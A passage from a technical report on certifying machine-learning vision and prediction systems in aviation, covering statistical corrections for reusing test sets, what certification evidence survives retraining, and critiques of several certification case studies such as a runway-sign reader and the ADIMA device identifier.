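Sheng and Lu tried a simple version of the second approach, sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. This helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and no warning sign worked best for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence became much less informative when Sheng and Lu did not know which questions the old model had answered correctly, and that information would not be available in flight either. A display that switched between two detectors would also be a new system,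 and its own failure rate would need to be tested.

### How a test set wears out

Rerunning the tests on each new model also raises the chance that an unacceptable model will eventually pass. The zero-failure rule gives 2,995 approaches for RWY-1, assuming developers make only one attempt. Each unacceptable model has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers test ten such models and the models' failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 40%.

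Testers can compensate by dividing α, the accepted chance of a wrong pass, by the number of attempts. This is called a Bonferroni correction. For ten attempts it gives

n ≥ ln(0.05 / 10) / ln(0.999) = 5,295.7

so the testers need 5,296 approaches without a failure. Ten attempts cost less than twice as much as one because the number of approaches grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Good detectors do suffer, however. One that fails on 1 in 10,000 approaches has a 59% chance of passing the longer test, compared with 74% for the shorter one.

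This correction works only if the developers learn nothing from each test except pass or fail, and stop at the first pass. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Under these conditions, the developers build the second model knowing only that the first failed, and the third knowing only that both failed, so there is just one possible sequence of ten models. If work continues after a pass, each new model can depend on which earlier ones passed, and the ten attempts could lead to any of 1,023 models. Dividing α by 1,023 raises the requirement to 9,922 approaches.

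Durand and colleagues suggested describing failures to the developers only in general terms, but even that increases the amount of testing needed. Suppose the testers choose one of four prepared descriptions after each failed attempt, such as "mostly at dusk". Ten attempts could then lead to 349,525 different models, and the testers would need 15,753 approaches. If they give the developers the failed images, there are too many possible models to correct for in practice.

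Training on those images weakens the test evidence even more. Suppose a detector fails on 8 of 5,296 approaches, or 1.5 in 1,000, and the developers add those eight to the training data. The new detector could pass the test by memorising the eight and still fail on 1.5 in 1,000 other approaches. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) warns that such a pass gives "a false sense of robustness", and recommends retesting with other failures that developers kept out of the retraining. The same applies to the adversarial images that EASA suggests adding to the training data.

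A developer can exploit a test set even without seeing any of the failed cases. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who started from the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes in turn and learned only whether each passed a test on the same 100 cases. Each test had a 10% chance of accepting a worse model. Without a correction for reusing the test set, at least one worse model passed in 75% of the simulations. The corrected methods kept this to 10%.

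### Sealed and fresh test sets

EASA warns that a return to training may invalidate the test data set. Whether it does depends on what the developers learned from the tests. If they studied the failures, the applicant needs new test data. The applicant has a good case for keeping the existing set if the developers saw only pass-or-fail results and the testers accounted for the extra attempts.

The table compares the options for up to ten models, again assuming 400 approaches a week. Testers withhold a sealed test set and its detailed results from the developers.

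| Method | Approaches needed | Flying time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed set, all results withheld until the tenth model is finished | 5,296 | 13 weeks | Developers cannot respond to a failure |
| Sealed set, pass or fail revealed, stop at the first pass | 5,296 | 13 weeks | Developers do not learn why a model failed |
| Sealed set, pass or fail revealed, work continues after a pass | 9,922 | 25 weeks | As above, and good models fail more often |
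| Fresh set for each model, 5% risk each | 29,950 | 75 weeks | Up to a 40% chance that a bad model passes at some point |
| Fresh set for each model, 5% risk overall | 52,960 | 132 weeks | Cost |

Using fresh test data for each attempt prevents memorisation and allows developers to study every failure. A bad model can still pass by chance, so testers who want to keep the risk of accepting one at 5% across the whole project have to correct for the number of attempts.

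Before the display enters service, the second method is the most practical. Developers can study failures on a separate development set and submit a model to the sealed test only when they expect it to pass. Renggli and colleagues' software supports this by counting how often a test set has been used and signalling when the limit is reached and a new set is needed. The old set can then be released to the developers.

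Collecting 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 models is considered practical because two to four engineers can label that many simple examples in a day. Flying that many approaches, however, would take Xwing's airline 75 to 150 weeks. Once the landing display's developers have trained on a released test set, the next test also needs different runways, because they may not train on any runway in the test data set.

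Test designs remain valid after retraining. For example, "an approach at dusk in rain, to a wet runway" is still a good abstract test case, and testers can use new approaches that match it. The labels on old test images also remain correct, so the images are still valuable for training and for comparing models.

Companies that expect many updates can use a less wasteful correction. In Feng and colleagues' methods, when an update passes, its share of α is transferred to later tests. Their most powerful method also requires developers to write down an update plan in advance, and it corrects less when the actual models resemble the planned ones. In a simulation with 15 tests of mostly beneficial updates, the plain correction approved two updates on average, while this method approved 5.5.

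Safety nets, which Christensen and colleagues check at every grid point, avoid the problem altogether. Developers can retrain as often as they like if they repeat the comparison and rebuild the safety net each time. This method doesn't work for the runway detector because there is no table of correct answers for it.

### Reproducible training

EASA asks applicants for evidence that training is reproducible, and for an analysis of how changes in the training data, the random starting weights and the settings affect it. "Reproducible" can mean two things here, and which evidence remains valid after retraining depends heavily on which one is meant.

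If developers repeat the training with the same images in the same order, the same random numbers, and the same software and hardware, and get identical weights, all the evidence about the model remains valid because the model is the same. An exact repeat also confirms that the recorded data produced the approved detector. It can be hard to achieve because training can magnify small rounding differences between processors.

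In the looser sense, repeated training produces models that perform about equally well. EASA's suggested methods check for this, for example by retraining on resampled data to see how much the results vary. Suppose five training runs produce detectors that fail on 0.2 to 0.4 of every 1,000 development approaches. A sixth would probably do about as well, but it could fail on different approaches, so it needs its own test. If the developers test all five on the sealed set and keep the best, they have used five attempts.

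### What survives

The table assumes that only the training data and the weights have changed.

| Evidence | Does it survive? | What the engineers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, ODD and DQRs | Yes | Check the new training data and look for derived requirements |
| Test designs and pass criteria | Yes | Nothing |
| Labelled test images | Yes, as data | Count the attempts, and replace the set if developers have studied or trained on it |
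| Results on corner errors, missed runways and uniform images (T1–T6, T10) | No | Rerun every test |
| "Outside ODD" tests (T7, T8) | Yes, if the surrounding software is unchanged | Rerun as a quick check |
| Image rate (T9) | Usually, if the network's structure, software and processor are unchanged | Confirm the worst-case time |
| Proofs about the network | No | Run the verifier again |
| Safety net | No | Repeat the comparison and rebuild it |
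| Match between trained and inference models | No | Convert the new model and compare again |
| Evidence that training is repeatable | Mostly, if the process is unchanged | Check that the new model falls within the expected range |
| The monitor's 1% miss rate | Only if it does not depend on which errors the detector makes | Review where the new detector fails |
| Failure rate in service | No | Use the saved images as new data |

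Retraining the detector can change the monitor's miss rate, which is easy to overlook because the monitor itself hasn't changed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the monitor misses 20% of the detector's errors at mountain airports and 1% elsewhere, but that the old detector made no errors at mountain airports. Retraining halves the number of errors, from 1 in 1,000 approaches to 1 in 2,000, but half of the remaining errors are now at mountain airports. The monitor therefore misses 10.5% of errors overall, up from 1%, and pilots see misleading guidance on about 5 in 100,000 approaches instead of 1.

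### Approving a series of models

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* adds feedback from operations to EASA's W-shaped process, which otherwise ends before the system enters service. The feedback comes from DevOps, the practice by which most software companies improve their products in short cycles, using experience from operation to plan the next version. The paper acknowledges that aviation cannot match the usual pace, because almost every release of an AI-based system needs certification. It also notes that two earlier reports, which applied EASA's process to landing guidance and traffic detection, left changes after certification for later work.

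Medical regulators have faced the same question. The US Food and Drug Administration was interested in letting manufacturers update machine-learning software while keeping it safe, and Feng and colleagues, several of whom work for the agency, wrote in response. An authority could approve in advance the rule for accepting updates, then check that the manufacturer follows it.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) describes one policy that compares each update with the original model and another that compares it with the currently approved model. The second encourages steady improvement, but if it allows a small loss of performance each time, the losses can add up. Suppose the policy allows each new runway detector to fail up to 10% more often than the last. After ten updates, a detector that began with 0.5 failures in 1,000 approaches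 could have 1.3 in 1,000, which violates RWY-1. Testing every version against RWY-1 prevents this drift, and comparing each version with the previous one can serve as an extra check for new failures.

Once the display is in service, fresh test data become much easier to collect. A fleet that makes a million approaches a year flies 2,995 of them in about a day. The testers should sample from a whole year, since one day's flights cover only one season. They still have to label the images, but they can run the new detector on them before any aircraft carries it.

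The operator should divide the runways between training and testing before any developer sees the images, and should record why it saved each image. Images from approaches where the monitor raised an alert are good training material, but a failure rate measured on them would be badly wrong, so the test needs approaches chosen at random.

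## What certification projects and case studies have shown

Collins Aerospace, a US avionics maker, has agreed with the FAA on how to show that a neural network at level D complies with the rules. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a cruising altitude, which pilots can accept or reject. A compact network performs the same task as an older algorithm that needed far more computing power.

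### An altitude adviser that replaces an algorithm

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company first sent the FAA a white paper. It covered the network's design and ODD, the training data and process, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The company and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only a small part of a larger program.

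Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify learned models. But their white paper gives no requirements, number of tests or error rates, so other applicants can follow its structure but can't reproduce its tests. The issue paper also establishes only how Collins may show compliance, which is a step before approval of the function.

They do not describe where Collins got its expected results, but the old algorithm could have supplied them, much as the original tables can for the collision-avoidance networks. If the algorithm took ten seconds per answer, a hundred computers would need about eight hours to produce the 299,572 expected results required to test a limit of 1 failure in 100,000. Flying the same number of approaches to test the runway detector would take 14 years.

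The testers would still need a sensible pass criterion, because two altitudes can be almost equally good. A limit on the extra fuel burned would be more useful than a limit on the difference in altitude.

### A runway-sign reader at level D

No such algorithm exists for reading a camera image, but Dmitriev and colleagues do not need one to argue that a frozen model can meet every level D objective. They assume that training takes place at system level, so the software team receives a finished network, much as it might receive a control diagram to turn into code.

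In this workflow, the same written requirements serve as both the system requirements and the high-level software requirements. The software requirements therefore comply with the system requirements and trace to them by definition, which meets two objectives. An assessor should review these requirements with particular care, because the usual comparison between the two levels is no longer possible.

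Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried the workflow on a hypothetical system that reads airport signs aloud to taxiing pilots. A network finds each sign in a camera image and classifies it as an instruction or information. Conventional character-recognition software then reads the text. The main requirements on the network were these:

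- find at least three signs in an image of 128 by 128 pixels
- recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, in normal light and clear visibility
- process each image within 100 milliseconds
- achieve an average detection precision above 95%

The team generated about 1,000 images of four US airports in a flight simulator, kept 500, and set aside 30% of those for testing. It also labelled about 50 real frames from videos of taxiing aircraft. A detection passed if the type of sign was right and the reported box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. Robustness tests used dark images, poor visibility and objects other than signs that had text on them. The team filed test images in folders named after the requirements, so reviewers could easily check that each requirement had a test. The network scored over 99% on the simulated and real images combined.

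That figure is less impressive than it looks because the team defined precision as the number of correct detections divided by the number of real signs, which most engineers would call recall. A network that found all 100 signs in a test set and also reported 50 that did not exist would score 100%. The robustness tests check for false signs, but the 95% requirement does not limit how many the network can report. The 50% overlap is a pass criterion that no requirement mentions.

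The team also kept training the network, testing it and studying its failures until it reached the required score on the test images. This was a good way to find faults, including labeling errors, but it turned the test set into development data. The team split the simulated images at random, so the same sign could appear in both the training and test images.

The real images are better evidence, but there are only 50 of them. Supporting a 5% limit would take 59, even if each image counts as an independent test and the network missed nothing. The team later trained the network further on these images, so they cannot be used to test the resulting network.

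Dmitriev and colleagues ran all the tests on an ordinary computer, without the aircraft's camera or processor, so they did not test the 100-millisecond limit on the target hardware. They left this work out because they considered it conventional. The case is good evidence that engineers can carry out the level D steps for a vision model, but weak evidence that this model would work at a new airport.

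### Two networks at level C

A later version of the system can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. This function raises the system to level C, where the weights and structural coverage become a problem. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, adds a second network and a monitor that compares the two, and argues that each network then needs only level D.

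To make the two networks as different as possible, the team gave them different structures and had different people write them in different programming languages and train them on images from different flight simulators. The monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks report the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

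The team set the minimum overlap at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, rather than basing it on safety. A safety requirement would start from how far off the box can be before the braking software makes a mistake. Two boxes of equal size can be half a sign's width apart and still exceed 0.32. The team also reports a mean overlap of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47, so at least one of the figures behind the threshold must be wrong.

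Of the 23 additional objectives they examined for level C, Dmitriev and colleagues met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the final code, and used the two-network architecture to justify the other five. Those five include traceability and structural coverage, so the level C argument depends on the networks failing independently. The team took sensible steps to make the networks differ but did not report how often both were wrong in the same way. The networks could share errors if, for example, both simulators draw airport signs cleaner than they are in reality.

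EASA would not accept this argument because it bans such reductions inside an ML constituent. The FAA might be more receptive in an individual project, but it would still need evidence of shared errors.

### ADIMA on real avionics hardware

Luettig and colleagues tested ADIMA, their system for identifying plugged-in devices, on the avionics computer they designed it for. ADIMA passes a series of currents through a device and measures the voltages. The same approach could control cabin lighting at level D or emergency lighting at level A.

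ADIMA contains two networks. The first, an autoencoder, compresses the voltage curve into two numbers and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on LEDs, it rebuilds the curves of other devices badly, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar device. If the error is small, the second network classifies the LED by colour. The training data for both networks came from 20 LEDs in each of four colours, with each LED measured 20 times.

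The main requirement, HR-1, is that ADIMA must identify each known colour and return an error for an unknown device. It must also predict the health of each LED with "minimal 5% false positives" (presumably at most 5%) and less than 1% false negatives.

| Device | First network: is it a healthy LED? | Second network: which colour? |
|---|---|---|
| New LED | Called 14% aged | Right every time |
| Aged LED | Called 16.5% new | Right in 83.3% of cases |
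| Motor or empty port | Rejected | Wrong every time, usually with 100% confidence |

The second network fails on motors because its four confidence scores must add up to 100%, so it has no output for "none of these". The first network rejects motors easily because its error is typically over a thousand times larger for an unknown device than for a new LED. For an aged LED, the error is less than twice that for a new one, which explains the confusion in the first two rows.

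If an aged LED counts as unhealthy, 14% and 16.5% are well outside the limits in HR-1. The team accepted both results, reasoning that a new LED can be poorly made and that an aged one still lights up. These may be good reasons to change HR-1, but an engineer should do so before the test. The test cases made the conflict easy to overlook because they only require the tester to check a table of right and wrong answers and set no limit on wrong answers.

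Further tests used longer cables and higher temperatures. One of the green LEDs was of a different type and unexpectedly behaved almost exactly like a blue one, so the first network accepted it and the second classified it as blue. Yellow LEDs also caused some errors at high temperatures. ADIMA passed the final test, in which it had to recognise seven LEDs connected to the real hardware and assign them to the right tasks.

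Luettig and colleagues then compared their work with EASA's objectives and found that they had not covered 13 objectives or parts of objectives, including LM-16 and IMP-12, the two that confirm that verification is complete. They note that several of the 13 do not apply to cabin lighting at level D. Emergency lighting at level A is outside what EASA accepts.

### Arguing from three properties

The same team also tried the Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the FAA. Instead of following a list of objectives, applicants argue that their product has three properties:

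- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what people want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

This exercise revealed more than the list because it made the team look for reasons to doubt its own argument. The team could not show that its ODD was complete or that it had thought of every device someone might plug in. It had no measure of whether it had tested enough, and it could not be sure it had found every source of unintended behaviour. The odd green LED shows that the doubt about the ODD was justified. The framework's drawback is that the authority must agree to each applicant's argument before anyone can rely on it.

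*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, applied the three properties to a harder case, a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system combines the estimates and steers through the autopilot. Because a failure could be catastrophic, the team assumed design assurance level A.

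The team used a public set of simulated images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. A network trained on 179,327 of them had a combined squared error of 2.7 to 3.7 on daytime test images and 15.7 on nighttime ones. All 26,396 test images showed the same runway. With the 5% correlation assumed earlier for the runway detector, any number of approaches to a single runway would provide no more evidence than 20 independent approaches.

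Nobody can judge whether the night result is a failure, because the requirement does not specify a permitted error or failure rate. The requirement is only that the network "shall compute the angle between the aircraft centerline and the runway centerline", and it does not cover distance from the centreline. The team translated the requirements into a formal language, but this did not add the missing numbers.

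For Innocuity, the team requires engineers to list every way the network could fail and write a requirement against each one, either for the network or for the equipment that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check works if the networks make different mistakes, but if glare or darkness misleads all three in the same way, their outputs agree and the crew gets no warning. Paul and colleagues leave the evidence for each argument to the engineers who apply it. They concede that it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete, the same gap that Luettig and colleagues found.

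### Numerical limits for a helicopter's landing guidance

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis from Turin written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes the kind of numbers that the FAA study lacks. It describes a hypothetical level C system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. A network uses the last 12 seconds of flight data to predict how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change in the next 10 seconds. This is regression, the prediction of a quantity instead of a category.

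An output fails if its error exceeds a threshold, and the share of failed outputs is the exceedance rate. Dalla Corte sets three requirements for a model whose misleading output would be a major failure:

- The exceedance rate on the whole test data set is at most 5% − ε, where ε is a margin for worse performance on new data.
- The exceedance rate is at most 7.5% in each critical bin, a set of conditions in which the model does especially badly.
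- The threshold is no larger than the error that the operation can tolerate.

Two test engineers applying these requirements would probably reach the same verdict, and the second requirement guards against a good average that hides a weakness. The problem is the tolerance of 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres), which Dalla Corte derives from a navigation standard for approaches. That may be adequate for finding the airport but not for lining up with a runway 45 metres wide. At 120 knots, a helicopter covers 0.33 nautical miles in ten seconds. On an approach to a north–south runway, a model that predicted only half of this movement would be within the tolerance every time.

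Dalla Corte does not derive the 5% limit from the system's permitted failure rate. He calls the proposed limits ambitious but achievable, and relies on monitoring and the pilots to catch errors. If the model produced five outputs a second, the 5% limit would allow 900 wrong outputs an hour. The thesis limits the probability of hardware failures with the same effect to 1 in 100,000.

European rules for landing systems in poor visibility provide a precedent for limits of about 5%, but they count failures per whole approach rather than per single output. Luettig and colleagues report that an applicant can show compliance at 90% confidence through at least 46 successful approaches. By the zero-failure rule, this excludes failure rates above 4.9%.

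The margin ε also has a price. Dalla Corte suggests calculating it with Hoeffding's inequality and accepting only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is too small. The number of independent observations is then

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.0001) / (2ε²)

A margin of 1% requires 49,518 observations. A margin of 5%, which allows no failed outputs, still requires 1,981, whereas a direct calculation for a test without failures gives only 180. Overlapping 12-second windows from the same flight are far from independent, so the test would need much more flight time than these counts suggest.

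The 7.5% limit has no margin for sampling error. In one example in the thesis, the worst bin holds 96 samples. Five failures there would give a failure rate of 5.2%, which is within the limit, but the true rate could still be above 10%. Dalla Corte reports no test results for the landing system and lists its verification as work still required.

### Applications for approval

Some companies have applied for approval of commercial products. Daedalean, which develops vision systems for aircraft, applied in December 2021 for approval of a system that detects other aircraft. According to the company's roadmap, the FAA wrote an issue paper and EASA a Certification Review Item in April 2022, and the company planned to get level C approval in 2023. It also planned landing guidance at level C in 2023 and at level B for emergency landings in 2024. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project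 with the FAA* reports that the company had tested landing guidance in a research project with the FAA, including flights to runways that were not in the training data.

These dates were too optimistic, at least in Europe. Luettig and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components. Bezzecchi and colleagues later reported that EASA was handling first applications from several manufacturers and expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Neither the roadmap nor the Bezzecchi paper records a final approval of a learned model, so the strongest documented result is still the agreed means of compliance for the altitude adviser.

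### What each project carried out

The table includes one case from outside aviation, the driving model that Mozumder and colleagues tested with generated images. They published seven requirements and the results for each, which is more detail than most of the aviation projects gave. But they were evaluating a test method and did not seek approval for the model.

| Case | Level | Carried out | Planned, left out or not reported | Requirement change |
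|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Cruise Level | D | Tests and agreed means of compliance | Test details and final approval | None reported |
| Sign reader, one network | D | Requirements, training and tests on simulated and real images | Camera and target hardware | None reported |
| Sign reader, two networks | C | Second network, monitor, links from images to data requirements | Target hardware and rate of shared errors | New architecture and data requirements |
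| ADIMA | D and A | Tests on target hardware with real devices | Confirmation that verification was complete | None, though results conflicted with HR-1 |
| Steering after touchdown | A | Hazard assessment, arguments and simulated tests | Accuracy limits and evidence for the arguments | None reported |
| Helicopter landing guidance | C | Hazard assessment and numerical limits | All test results | None reported |
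| Driving model | None | Seven requirements and tests on generated images | Approval | Testers proposed adding a distance to the red-light rule |

None of these projects changed a requirement after testing, then retested against it and reached a new verdict. The sign reader came closest when it moved from level D to level C. The team kept the original functional requirements, added eight on the architecture and wrote new ones for the images. The team also built a tool that links each image to the data requirements it meets and charts how well the images cover those requirements.

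One of the original requirements is that the system shall recognise signs less than 75 metres away. The new data requirements specify images taken from 10 to 16 metres, divided into three bands. The coverage chart compares images only with the data requirements, so it could show all three bands full even if the data included no sign at 50 metres. To find the gap, a reviewer would have to trace the data requirements back to the original requirement and compare the distances.
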